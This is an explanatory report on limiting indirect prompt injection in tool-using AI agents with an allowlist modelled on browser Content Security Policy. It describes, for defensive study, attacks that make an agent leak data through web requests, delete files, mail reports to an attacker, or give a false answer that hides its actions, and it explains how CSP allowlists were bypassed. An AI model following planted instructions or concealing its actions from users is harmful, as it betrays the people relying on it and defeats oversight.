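# Can an allowlist modelled on Content Security Policy limit the damage from instructions injected into an AI agent?

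## What an injected instruction can do to an agent with tools

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions such as sending mail, fetching a page or running a command. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it. If the model follows these injected instructions, the stranger can use the agent's tools for as long as the model keeps following them. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

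One way to limit the damage is an allowlist, which lists what the agent may do. The software around the model enforces it by refusing everything else. Browsers already enforce a similar list under Content Security Policy (CSP), the standard by which a website declares what its pages may load, run and connect to. The equivalent for an agent would list the addresses it may contact, the tools it may call and the values it may pass to them. Whoever deploys the agent would write this list in advance, once for the whole deployment. How much the list could achieve depends on what an injected instruction can get an agent to do.

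### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or delete a file by itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out these actions. At the start of a task, the harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the values to pass to it, in a format that software can parse. The harness runs the tool or rejects the call, then adds the result, as text, to everything the model has received so far. The model then processes the longer text and produces either another tool call or an answer for the user.

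Suppose a user asks when the budget meeting is. The model proposes searching the mailbox for "budget meeting", and the harness runs the search and returns the text of three emails. The model then uses the request and the emails to write its answer. For a harder task, the model and the harness go through this loop more times.

Every action the agent takes in the outside world therefore goes through the harness. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. Tools also return content directly into the model's input, so anyone who can put text in a tool's result can get it to the model. If a tool reads email, anyone who knows the address can do this by sending a message.

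### Why a model can follow a planted instruction

The model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are word fragments. This sequence includes the deployer's standing instructions, the user's request and the body of an email from an unknown sender. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) traces the vulnerability to injected instructions to this arrangement. Models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but they cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on its source. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train models to give less weight to the text inside them. This helps, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence.

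Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Nobody has an equally reliable remedy for language models. Google's engineers, writing for Chrome for Developers (2026), conclude that safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model itself because these models are probabilistic.

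A blanket rule against following instructions found in emails would not work either, because it would stop the agent from carrying out the requests in a colleague's message when the user asks it to. Such a message differs from an attack in who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model has to infer both from the text.

The attacks considered here are indirect injections, in which the malicious text reaches the agent inside a web page, a document or a tool's output, so the attacker never talks to the agent. In a direct injection, the user types the malicious text. Indirect injections seem harder to defend against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, direct attacks rarely succeeded and attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

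### Three conditions for data theft

An agent that follows a planted instruction does not necessarily lose any data. Willison names three conditions that together make theft possible:

- the agent has access to private data;
- the agent takes in untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the agent has some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

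This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent with no private data has none to leak, and an agent that reads only trusted text never encounters the attacker's instruction. An agent that cannot send data out can still collect it, but the attacker never receives it.

Sending email meets the last condition, but Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request also meets it, even if it only loads an image, and so does a link that the user clicks. A single tool can meet all three conditions. His example is GitHub's official connector for agents, which could read public issue reports (where an attacker can write), read private code repositories, and open pull requests that exposed what it had read.

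Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated thefts of this sort between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data had left rather than by training the model to recognise the attack.

The Frontier Model Forum discusses a general rule along these lines, under which no agent may have all three properties at once. It applies the rule to an email agent, which could process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. The brief acknowledges that each restriction takes away something a user might want. The three properties also concern only data theft, and an agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do serious harm without leaking any private data.

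### Preventing an injection and limiting its damage

One kind of defence against injection, prevention, tries to stop the model from following the planted text, either by training it to resist or by running classifiers that flag suspicious content before the model acts on it. These methods reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that are claimed to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security and an attacker can rephrase a blocked attack and try again.

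Containment is designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, so it restricts what can happen next. In an example from an article by the technology publisher O'Reilly, an agent handles procurement under a policy kept outside the model. The agent may approve invoices only from registered vendors and only up to $50,000, and a human must approve anything above $10,000. When the agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, a few lines of ordinary code compare the amount with the limit and discard the proposal before it reaches a payment system. The check does not depend on why the agent proposed the payment. Comparing two numbers is much simpler than deciding whether a text is a disguised attack, which is an open-ended problem because attackers can keep inventing new disguises.

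The method works only if the action reaches the check as a structured tool call. If the agent instead wrote "please approve the Acme invoice", another system would have to interpret the sentence, and it would probably be a language model with the same weakness. Even with structured calls, containment limits the loss only as well as the policy does, and the policy in the example would still pass a fraudulent invoice for $9,000 in the name of a registered vendor.

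An allowlist can limit the damage from an injected instruction, but it does not detect the instruction or make the model less likely to follow it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that an injection with little effect in a tightly restricted agent could cause a data leak or unauthorised changes in an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials.

### How often current models still follow planted instructions

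The newest models have become much harder to trick into following planted text, but attackers still succeed, so there is reason to limit the damage they can do.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) analyses a large public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

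The best detail on a more recent model comes from the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The results depend heavily on the kind of attacker. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, tried a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had already worked across several models. Given 15 attempts, an attacker using that set had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, and 0% in the tool-use scenarios. The chance was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

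Gray Swan also built an adaptive attacker, a program that refines its attacks by trial and error, and trained and tested it on the same 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the success rate fell to 12.80%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

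Without the probes, every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate cybersecurity filter diverts a request. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed the attacker's instructions in none of them. The test also favoured the attacker, who had 200 attempts at each scenario and had practised on all of them. The 57% figure is therefore not the risk to an ordinary user. But users deal with the whole product, including the older model, and some attacks on it succeeded in this test. In a separate test on browser tasks, Anthropic's full set of safeguards stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 across 110 scenarios.

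The test closest to everyday office work is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, which plants attacks in realistic professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The margins of error are between two and just over four percentage points, so the order of the first two could easily be reversed. The average across the 21 models in the original test was 34.9%. PromptArmor is a security vendor and advertises the benchmark by its high success rates against leading models, which is a reason to read the figures as the success rates of a skilled and motivated attacker.

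Even the lowest of these rates is a problem when attempts cost almost nothing. Anthropic notes that an attacker need not choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 2.4%, about 24 of a thousand assistants would comply. This figure is rough because a benchmark averages over many attacks, while a real attacker would send the most effective one. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails built to manipulate both AI assistants and their users.

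### An office assistant and four attacks

The rest of this report uses an invented deployment as its test case. A company gives its staff an office assistant that can read mail, search files, fetch web pages, send mail and delete files. All five tools have legitimate uses, including deletion, since people ask for help clearing out old drafts. The assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions, because the mailbox and files hold private data, strangers can write to the mailbox and the web, and data can leave by mail or web request. At first, the harness executes every tool call the model proposes.

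An email that looks like a routine enquiry arrives from outside the company. It contains text that a human reader will not see but that the harness passes to the model with the rest of the email. This example assumes that prevention has failed and the model follows the hidden instructions. The attacker tries four things.

- Attack A: The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The agent searches the files for salary data and then fetches a page from the attacker's site, with the salaries written into the address. A web address can carry extra text after the name of the site, and the server at the other end receives that text as part of the request. The page that comes back can be blank. Fetching looks like a way of reading, but here the request itself delivers the data.
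- Attack B: The user asks for the same summary, and the agent deletes a folder of project files along the way. Nothing in the task requires a deletion.
- Attack C: The user asks the agent to send the quarterly report to a colleague. The agent calls the send-mail tool, as the task requires, and attaches the right report. The recipient is the attacker.
- Attack D: The user asks where negotiations with a supplier stand. The agent reads the correspondence and answers that the supplier has accepted the company's price, when the supplier has refused it. The agent sends nothing and deletes nothing. The user may still sign an order on the strength of the answer.

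Attacks A and C are thefts and need all three of Willison's conditions. Attack B needs only untrusted content and a tool that can destroy something, and attack D needs only untrusted content and a user who believes the answer. An attacker can also combine these attacks. Dziemian and colleagues built their competition around concealment, in which the agent takes a harmful action and then gives the user a final answer that shows no sign of it. Most users see only that answer, so a false summary can hide a theft or a deletion.

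The company has to write its allowlist before the email arrives, without knowing what the email will contain. The same list has to serve every task the staff give the agent, including those that require sending a report or deleting a draft. Which of the four attacks can such a fixed list stop?

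## How Content Security Policy decides what a page may load and run

Websites had a problem like the office assistant's long before AI agents existed. A page on a message board mixes code from the board's programmers with text from strangers, and the visitor's browser receives both together. If a stranger's text contains code, the browser may run that too. Content Security Policy is meant to limit the harm such code can do.

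### Cross-site scripting

Most web pages contain scripts, which are JavaScript programs that the browser runs as it displays the page. Browsers keep sites apart by origin, meaning the scheme, host name and port of a web address. A script on one origin generally cannot read another origin's data, so a page from an unknown site cannot read the user's messages on the board. But every piece of JavaScript on a page runs with access to all the data of that page's origin, as West (2011) explains in *Content Security Policy*.

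An attacker who wants the data therefore tries to run a script inside the board's own pages, an attack called cross-site scripting (XSS). *Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy* (Stamm, Sterne and Markham, 2010) gives the example of an attacker who posts a message containing markup that loads a script from the attacker's site. The board stores the message and shows it to later visitors. Each visitor's browser then runs the script as if it belonged to the board, so the script can read whatever the visitor can read there.

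The attack works because the browser cannot distinguish the site's intended content from injected content. Willison traces prompt injection to much the same weakness in language models.

Unlike prompt injection, XSS can in principle be prevented completely. West notes that properly escaping every piece of data would eliminate these attacks. Escaping replaces the characters that have a special meaning in web pages with harmless equivalents, so the browser displays the attacker's code instead of running it. But a large site prints strangers' text in many places, and one omission is enough to allow an attack. Stamm and colleagues at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued that such checks are never perfect and that the browser should also stop an injected script when it tries to run.

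Mozilla announced CSP in June 2009. In Mozilla's *Shutting Down XSS with Content Security Policy* (2009), the security manager Brandon Sterne predicted that XSS would be extremely difficult against a site that used the policy. Firefox 4 was the first browser to include it, and others followed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, then took over the specification. The third version, W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), is still a working draft, dated 13 August, but browsers have adopted many of its features.

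### How the browser reads a policy

A web server sends each page with headers, which are lines of information for the browser that the user does not normally see. The site puts its policy in a header called `Content-Security-Policy`. A stranger who can add text to the page usually cannot change the headers, so the policy stays as the site wrote it. A short policy for the message board might be:

```
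Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example
```

The browser splits this text at the semicolon into two rules, called directives. Each directive starts with a name that determines the kind of resource it governs, followed by a list of permitted sources. Here `img-src` permits images from the board's own origin, written as `'self'`, and from a separate image server. Other directives include `script-src` for scripts, `font-src` for fonts and `connect-src` for the connections that scripts open to send or receive data.

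This policy has no directive for scripts or fonts, so the browser falls back on `default-src` and permits them only from the board's own origin. A specific directive replaces the default entirely, so `img-src` has to repeat `'self'`. The W3C suggests starting with `default-src 'none'`, which permits nothing, and then adding the kinds of resource the page needs. If a policy has neither a default nor a specific directive for some kind of resource, the browser loads it from anywhere.

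If the same directive appears twice in one policy, the browser uses the first and ignores the second. An administrator who added a second, stricter `img-src` at the end of the board's policy might not notice that it had no effect.

An entry in a source list can be as broad as `https:`, which matches any site with a secure connection, or as narrow as a single file. An asterisk before a host name covers all its subdomains. Before sending a request, the browser compares the requested address with each entry and permits the request if any entry matches. It checks again whenever a server redirects the request.

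Redirects make entries that name a folder or file less precise, because after a redirect the browser ignores the folder and file names and checks only the rest of the entry. Suppose a policy permits images from the whole of one site and from a single folder on a second site. The browser blocks a direct request for an image in a different folder on the second site, but it loads the same image if the first site redirects to it. The W3C accepts this loss of precision to protect privacy. If browsers checked the full path after a redirect, a hostile page could try many paths and learn from the blocked requests where another site had redirected the user.

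### Five requests under one policy

Suppose the board sends the policy above, and an attacker has put markup into one of its pages. The table shows how the browser handles five things the page might then try to do.

| Attempt | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load a script file from the board's own server | `default-src`, because there is no `script-src`; the address matches `'self'` | Allowed |
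| Run a script that sits directly in the text of the page | `default-src`, because there is no `script-src`; nothing in the list permits inline scripts | Blocked |
| Load an image from the attacker's server | `img-src`; the server is not on the list | Blocked |
| Send data to the attacker's server with the JavaScript function `fetch()` | `default-src`, because there is no `connect-src`; the server is not on the list | Blocked |
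| Submit a form to the attacker's server | None, because there is no `form-action` and `default-src` does not cover forms | Allowed |

The second attempt uses an inline script, which is code in the page itself rather than in a separate file. The browser cannot use addresses to tell the attacker's inline script from the site's own, because both come from the board's server. If a policy has a `script-src` or a `default-src`, CSP therefore blocks all inline scripts, including the site's own, unless the policy expressly permits them. The keyword `'unsafe-inline'` permits all of them, including the attacker's, and the W3C advises developers not to use it. By default, such a policy also stops running scripts from turning text into code, since the text may have come from an attacker.

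Blocking the image matters because an image request can carry data in its address, as the web request does in attack A on the office assistant. The `fetch()` call could come from a script that the policy allowed to run, such as a library on the board's own server that an attacker had tampered with. The script would still run, but it could not use `fetch()` to send what it found to the attacker's server.

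The form gets through because `default-src` is a fallback only for directives that govern loading resources. An attacker could inject a false login form, and a visitor who filled it in would send the attacker their password. The board can prevent this by adding `form-action 'self'`. Links are another exception. Stamm and colleagues explain that when a user clicks a link, the browser follows it without checking whether the policy permits the destination. They considered tricking a user into clicking to be outside CSP's scope.

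### What the ban on inline scripts costs

Programmers wrote inline scripts long before CSP, so a site that adopts CSP's ban on them must first move its own out of its pages. Stamm and colleagues measured this work on a private copy of the site where Mozilla distributes browser add-ons. A scan found 125 script tags containing code, 182 pieces of code attached to page elements such as buttons, and 18 links that ran code. When the researchers turned on the ban, some drop-down menus were empty.

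The researchers had never worked on the site, but they needed only about four hours to change most of the code that the scan had found. They then browsed the site again with the full policy and saw no violations. When they planted an inline script and an image from another domain, the browser blocked both. This was an easy test, since the designers of CSP ran it themselves on one moderately sized site and tried only two simple injections. It showed that the mechanism worked and that one real site could adopt it, but not how well policies written by thousands of other sites would protect them.

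### Several policies, and policies that only report

A server can send more than one policy with a page. The browser checks each request against all of them and blocks it if any enforced policy forbids it. If one policy has `connect-src 'none'` and another permits connections to a particular server, the browser still blocks those connections. Adding a policy can therefore only restrict the page further.

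This helps when different people are responsible for the same site. In an example from Mozilla's *Security/CSP/Specification*, the original and now outdated specification, the server's administrators forbid scripts from other sites, and a project group adds a second policy that also forbids outside audio and video. The group can tighten the rules for its own pages but can't loosen the administrators' rules. But anyone who wants to permit something new has to change every policy that forbids it.

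A site can also send a policy under a different header, `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`. The browser checks requests against this policy but blocks nothing. It reports each violation to an address the site chooses, and each report includes the page, what the policy would have blocked and which directive applied. The W3C describes a gradual process in which developers write a policy from their best guess of how the site behaves, watch the reports, and enforce the policy once they are confident in it. Because the browser handles each policy separately, a site can test a stricter policy while it enforces the current one.

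Enforced policies can also produce reports, which can alert a site to an attack. Stamm and colleagues pointed out that reports from even a few visitors with a supporting browser could reveal a flaw that affected everyone else. But the W3C warns developers to treat reports as attacker-controlled data and to escape their contents before displaying them, since a report can include part of the injected script.

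### Authorising a script by its source or by a mark

In Mozilla's original design, the browser allowed or blocked a script based on where it came from. Stamm and colleagues reasoned that an attacker would have to inject a script tag, point it at an approved server and control the contents of the script there. The protection therefore depends on which scripts an attacker can get approved servers to deliver. A reader commenting on Mozilla's 2009 announcement wrote that the policy would not help if malicious code sat on an approved server. In 2016, *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* by Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues reported flaws that let attackers bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies they found on the web.

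Later versions of CSP added a second method, in which the site marks the individual scripts it wants to run. The mark can be a nonce, a random value that the server generates each time it sends the policy. The server puts the nonce in the header and in each script tag it writes, and the browser runs a script only if the two values match. An attacker who posts a message on the site cannot predict the nonce, so the browser does not run a script in that message, even though it arrives in the same page as the site's own code.

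The method depends on keeping the nonce secret and never reusing it, because anyone who can guess the nonce can run any script. The W3C therefore calls for a new value every time and recommends at least 128 random bits. An attacker may also try to use the site's nonce without guessing it, by placing an unfinished script tag just before one of the site's own. The browser may then read the two as a single tag, with the attacker's script address and the site's nonce. In its draft, the W3C tells browsers to look for signs of this trick before they accept a nonce.

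The other mark is a hash, a short value that the browser computes from the exact text of a script. The browser runs an inline script only if its hash is listed in the site's policy. If an attacker changes a single character, the hash no longer matches. Hashes suit pages that are the same for every visitor, since the server does not need to generate anything new. However, the site has to update the policy whenever it edits a script.

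These methods give different guarantees. A host entry allows any script that a given server delivers. A nonce shows that the script tag came from the site, but the file that the tag points to can still change. A hash fixes the text of the script. All three require the site's developers to know which scripts they meant to include. Whether anyone could mark an agent's legitimate instructions in a similar way is a harder question.

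### Strict CSP

Marking every script is difficult when scripts load other scripts. A site may include another company's map or advertising script, which then loads more files from addresses that the company changes without notice. The keyword `'strict-dynamic'` deals with this by letting any script with a valid nonce or hash load further scripts. The browser then ignores any host names in the `script-src` list.

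The trusted script may add another script by creating a script element directly through the browser's programming interface. If it writes a script tag into the page as text instead, the browser blocks the new script unless it has its own nonce or hash. Injected scripts usually enter a page as text, so this restriction keeps most of them out.

The W3C gives the name Strict CSP to a policy that combines nonces or hashes with `'strict-dynamic'` and also limits the page's base address. For example:

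```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-RANDOM' 'strict-dynamic'; base-uri 'none'
```

The server replaces `RANDOM` with a new value each time it sends the page. The `base-uri` directive stops an attacker from getting around the nonce by changing the page's base address. Pages often give only the last part of a script's address, and the browser works out the rest from the base address, so changing it could make a tag with the correct nonce load its script from the attacker's server.

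The W3C describes Strict CSP as an effective and deployable defence against XSS, but it also advises developers to avoid `'strict-dynamic'` where they can. With `'strict-dynamic'`, if a trusted script uses data that an attacker can influence to choose what to load, the browser will load what the attacker chose. Developers have to check their own code for this, because the policy no longer contains a list of hosts that could stop it.

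The example policy also does not restrict images, fonts or connections, so a script that it allows to run can send data anywhere. To limit where data goes, a site needs directives like those the message board used.

### Limits of the standard

The W3C says that sites should not rely on CSP as their first line of defence against injected content. They should check what they receive and escape what they display, and use CSP to reduce the harm when those measures fail. Mozilla's original specification contained a similar warning, despite the confident tone of the 2009 announcement.

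Exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, is hard to prevent because a single unrestricted kind of request is enough to leak the data. The W3C gives the example of a policy that forbids all images, scripts and fonts but still lets data leave through other requests, such as a prefetch, in which the browser loads something in advance because the user may need it soon. Adding `default-src 'none'` would restrict many of these requests. But if the policy then permits images from anywhere, an attacker can put the data in an image address and send it to any server, so the policy protects the data only as well as its least restrictive directive does.

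West, who became an editor of the standard, argues in *Connection Allowlists* that CSP is poorly suited to preventing data leaks. Its directives treat images, fonts and scripts separately, although a leak through a font request does as much damage as one through an image request. CSP also covers some connections badly, including DNS prefetch, in which the browser looks up a server's numerical address in advance. West proposes a separate header with one list of permitted destinations for all of a page's connections.

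Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced a public test of the proposed header in April and suggested it for sites that run AI-generated code. Unlike the directives in the message board's policy, the new list also covers navigation to other pages. According to Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026), Chrome 152 introduces the feature, and if a site leaves its outside login provider off the list, users may no longer be able to sign in.

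A reader had suggested something similar in a comment on Mozilla's announcement in 2009. The browser could let injected code run but stop it from sending data anywhere except back to the site, instead of deciding which code may run. An address list for an agent would work the same way, by restricting only where the agent could connect.

Even a script whose exact code the site has approved can do harm if an attacker controls when it runs. The W3C illustrates this with a button that transfers all of a user's money. The site approves the button's code by its hash, expecting it to run only when the user clicks. An attacker who can inject text into the page can copy that code into a script that runs without a click. Because the code is identical, the hash matches and the browser makes the transfer. Attack C on the office assistant similarly uses the send-mail tool, which the company meant to allow,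 and changes only who receives the report.

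## How CSP allowlists failed in practice

The message board's policy listed only its own server and one image server. Many real sites also load scripts from advertisers, analytics companies and public code libraries, so their lists are longer. Each entry allows every script that the host will deliver. In practice these lists protected very few sites. An agent's address list would contain the same kind of entry, so it matters which causes of this failure would also affect an agent.

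### Testing 26,011 policies

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google took their policies from the company's search index. The index then held about 106 billion pages, all crawled within roughly the previous 20 days. About 3.9 billion of these pages, from roughly 1.7 million host names, carried a policy. Counting host names would have been misleading, because a million of them belonged to five e-commerce applications. The researchers therefore counted each distinct policy once, ignoring random values and the order of the directives, which left 26,011 policies.

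They then ran automated checks on each policy. The question was whether an attacker who could already inject markup into a page could also get a script to run there. A policy failed if it had any of these faults:

- it permitted inline scripts and had no nonce;
- it restricted scripts but not plug-ins such as Flash, which could run scripts as well;
- it contained a general wildcard or a whole scheme such as `https:`, so that scripts could come from any server;
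- it listed a host with a known unsafe endpoint, meaning an address on that host that an attacker could use to run code of their own.

The table gives the share of policies with each fault. Many policies had more than one.

| Policies | Number | Inline scripts | No plug-in rule | Any server | Unsafe listed host | Bypassed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 84.38% | 12.04% | 22.12% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
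| Enforced policies meant to stop XSS | 22,425 | 87.63% | 9.4% | 21.48% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict policies (no inline scripts, no general wildcards) | 2,437 | 0% | 14.28% | 0% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

The last row is better evidence about allowlists than the famous 94.72% figure. Most of the policies behind that figure permitted inline scripts, so they would have failed whatever hosts they listed. The policies in the last row were free of the obvious mistakes, but about half still failed, and 41.65% listed at least one unsafe host.

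These figures measure how many allowlists were unsafe, not how often attacks succeeded. An attacker still needs a flaw that lets them inject something, and a site with a useless policy is no worse off than a site with none. The researchers were also promoting an alternative, `'strict-dynamic'`, in the same paper. However, their program looked for only two kinds of unsafe endpoint, so the true share of unsafe lists was probably higher.

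### How an approved host can run an attacker's code

The first kind of unsafe endpoint is a callback endpoint, which returns data as a small script that calls a function on the page. The page names the function in the address of its request. An attacker can put code there instead, and the service sends the code back at the start of its script. The browser runs it because the script came from an approved host. The researchers tested for this by changing the function name in request addresses and checking whether the new name came back. They found callback endpoints on 194,908 domains. Only 39% of these bypasses allowed arbitrary code. The rest let an attacker call functions already on the page, which the researchers considered about as harmful in real applications.

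The researchers also searched for script libraries that evaluate page content. AngularJS, a popular web application library, looks for templates in the page and executes the expressions in them. An attacker who can inject text can write a template and load AngularJS from a listed host, and the library will execute the template's expressions. This works even if the site doesn't use AngularJS, as long as there is a copy anywhere on a listed host. AngularJS also had a CSP-compatible mode that interpreted expressions without the browser function that CSP blocks. The researchers found copies of AngularJS on 101,330 domains.

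A browser may also run a response as a script if it happens to be valid JavaScript, even though the site's developers intended it as something else. The response could be an error message that repeats part of the request, a table of data, or a file that a user has uploaded.

Listing a single file instead of a whole host doesn't reliably avoid these problems, because browsers ignore the path after a redirect. One listed host that forwards visitors to other addresses can be enough to defeat the restriction. Many sites forward visitors this way, often as part of logging in.

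None of these features is a vulnerability in itself. A callback endpoint does its owner no harm, so the owner, who may never have heard of CSP, has no reason to remove it. It becomes a vulnerability only when someone else adds the host to an allowlist. The templates and lenient parsing are specific to browsers, but an agent's list of allowed addresses would also depend on features that the owners of other sites added for their own purposes.

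### Why longer lists fail more often

A single unsafe host is enough to defeat a policy, so each host added to the list makes failure more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each host independently has a 5% chance of having an unsafe endpoint. The chance that a list of *n* hosts contains at least one unsafe host is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for 3 hosts and 46% for 12.

The real lists did much worse. The median policy in the Google data listed 12 hosts and the longest listed 512. Very short lists were fairly safe, but Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of the policies that listed 12 hosts. The same formula gives that result if each host has a 22% chance of being unsafe.

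Sites choose the same popular services, which tend to be unsafe, but the formula assumes that they choose hosts independently. Of the 15 hosts that policies most often listed for scripts, 14 had unsafe endpoints. Twelve of these let attackers bypass any policy that listed them. The other two did so only if the policy also let scripts run text as code, a setting that appeared in about 82% of script rules. The researchers' program found no unsafe endpoints on the remaining host, which belonged to Facebook.

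Fixing the most popular hosts would not have solved the problem. An attacker could bypass 68% of all the policies using only ten hosts. If the owners of those hosts had removed every callback endpoint and copy of AngularJS, an attacker could still have bypassed 66% through other listed hosts.

### The work of keeping a list current

Google struggled to maintain an allowlist for Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Its engineers introduced a policy in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long paths and still included a callback endpoint. The engineers then switched to nonces with `'strict-dynamic'`, and had not needed to change the policy again by the time they published their paper in 2016.

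*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to track the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. One of them, Airbnb, struggled to enforce an allowlist. It started in November 2014 with a report-only policy that listed 17 sites for scripts. The list had grown to 21 by late March 2015, when Airbnb gave up on it and allowed scripts from any HTTPS site. Airbnb began enforcing a policy on 1 May, switched it off eight days later, and restored it before the end of the month. Over the next two and a half years it changed the policy 222 times, mostly to update the hashes of its own scripts, while still allowing scripts from any HTTPS site. It first enforced a list of specific sites in January 2018 and withdrew it after three days. A second attempt in March lasted until the end of the study, by which time the list had 33 sites.

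Of 449 sites that tested content restrictions in report-only mode, more than half never enforced any policy, and only 130 enforced one that restricted content. Another 79 sites abandoned CSP after using it for at least a year.

The archive gives only partial evidence of why they stopped. Roth and colleagues examined 63 sites that had given up restricting content. On 15 they could identify something the last policy had blocked, and on nine of those, code from another company was at least partly responsible. Another 25 had been listing more and more outside companies before they gave up. This fits the history of Airbnb and Google Maps, where somebody had to update the list whenever the software changed.

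An allowlist can also become unsafe without being edited. Roth and colleagues found listed domains whose registration had expired or that had never been registered, so an attacker could have bought them and become an approved source of scripts. Other entries were misspelled, including one that stayed on Experian's list for seven months. Some names pointed to private network addresses, where an attacker on the visitor's local network could answer in place of the intended server. Of the 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, 50 (13%) had at least one of these faults. The remedy is to check who owns each domain before listing it, and to keep checking. An agent's allowlist would need the same care, because these faults lie in the domain names rather than in the browser.

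### How developers choose the entries

Allowlists might have worked better if developers had written narrower ones. For *12 Angry Developers* (2021), Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed 12 developers with CSP experience and asked them to write a policy for a small note-taking application with the usual obstacles, including inline scripts and scripts from other companies. Ten permitted an outside company's whole domain, and only one listed the file's exact address. None used a nonce for the outside scripts, although the researchers considered that the easiest and safest solution.

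This was partly because the developers followed the advice they found. Popular guides used whole domains in their main examples and presented nonces only as a way to permit inline scripts. Tools that generate a policy from an existing site also listed addresses or whole domains, and four developers started from a generated policy.

Ten of the 12 volunteers mentioned a lack of time or money, and half said that security was often a secondary goal. Reports of blocked content were supposed to make the work easier, but browser extensions set off false alarms. One developer described a faulty policy that produced hundreds of errors per page and overwhelmed the server collecting them. A sample of 12 volunteers, mostly in Germany, can't establish how common these problems are. Their choices match the broad entries in the Google data, though, where about 70% of script rules used an asterisk to cover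 all the subdomains of a domain.

### Channels the policy did not govern

*Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) examined whether CSP could keep data in the page when an attacker's script was already running. It used a policy that permitted scripts from the site itself and forbade loading anything else.

Data could still escape through prefetching. When a page contains a link, the browser may look up the linked host before anyone clicks. An attacker's script can put stolen data in a link's host name, and the lookup then carries that name to a name server the attacker controls. The page never requests anything from a web server, so CSP has no request to check against its allowlist. Some browsers also fetched whole files in advance despite the policy. The script could observe whether each fetch succeeded, so the attacker's server could send back one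 bit per fetch.

Van Acker and colleagues generated a test page for each combination of settings, opened it for five seconds, and checked whether the data arrived. All 12 browsers they tested leaked data in at least some conditions, including the nine that supported CSP. The browsers date from around 2015 and their behaviour has since changed, but West proposed a single list of connections in response to gaps of this kind.

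The researchers also found that security experts disagreed about whether CSP was meant to stop data leaks. Mozilla promised in its original paper that it would. In discussions at the W3C, some participants said this had never been a goal, while an editor of the standard wanted to keep trying. Researchers including Van Acker had built two systems for isolating untrusted code on the assumption that CSP did prevent leaks. An agent's address list has a clearer purpose, since the main reason to have one is to prevent thefts like attack A. The list therefore has to cover every kind of connection the agent can cause, including name lookups.

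Even with complete coverage, an allowlist can permit hosts that accept data from anyone. Many sites list an analytics service, which records how visitors use a page. An attacker can open an account with the same service, send the stolen data there, and read it by logging in. HUMAN Security, a security vendor, demonstrated this with Google Analytics and the policy that Twitter then used. The policy could permit or forbid the analytics host, but it could not distinguish Twitter's account from the researchers' account. A fix would have to check the account identifier in each request as well as the host. If the office assistant could contact such a service, attack A would succeed without any request to the attacker's own site.

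### Adoption ten years later

CSP has continued to spread despite these results. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey reports a policy on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Among policies with a `script-src` directive, 92% contain `'unsafe-inline'`, the keyword that permits inline scripts, and 77% let scripts run text as code.

The 92% figure slightly overstates the problem, because browsers that support nonces ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the policy also contains a nonce. Some sites include both so that they keep working in very old browsers. About 20% of these policies use nonces. Even if all of those also contain `'unsafe-inline'`, roughly 70% of all the policies probably still permit any inline script, including an attacker's.

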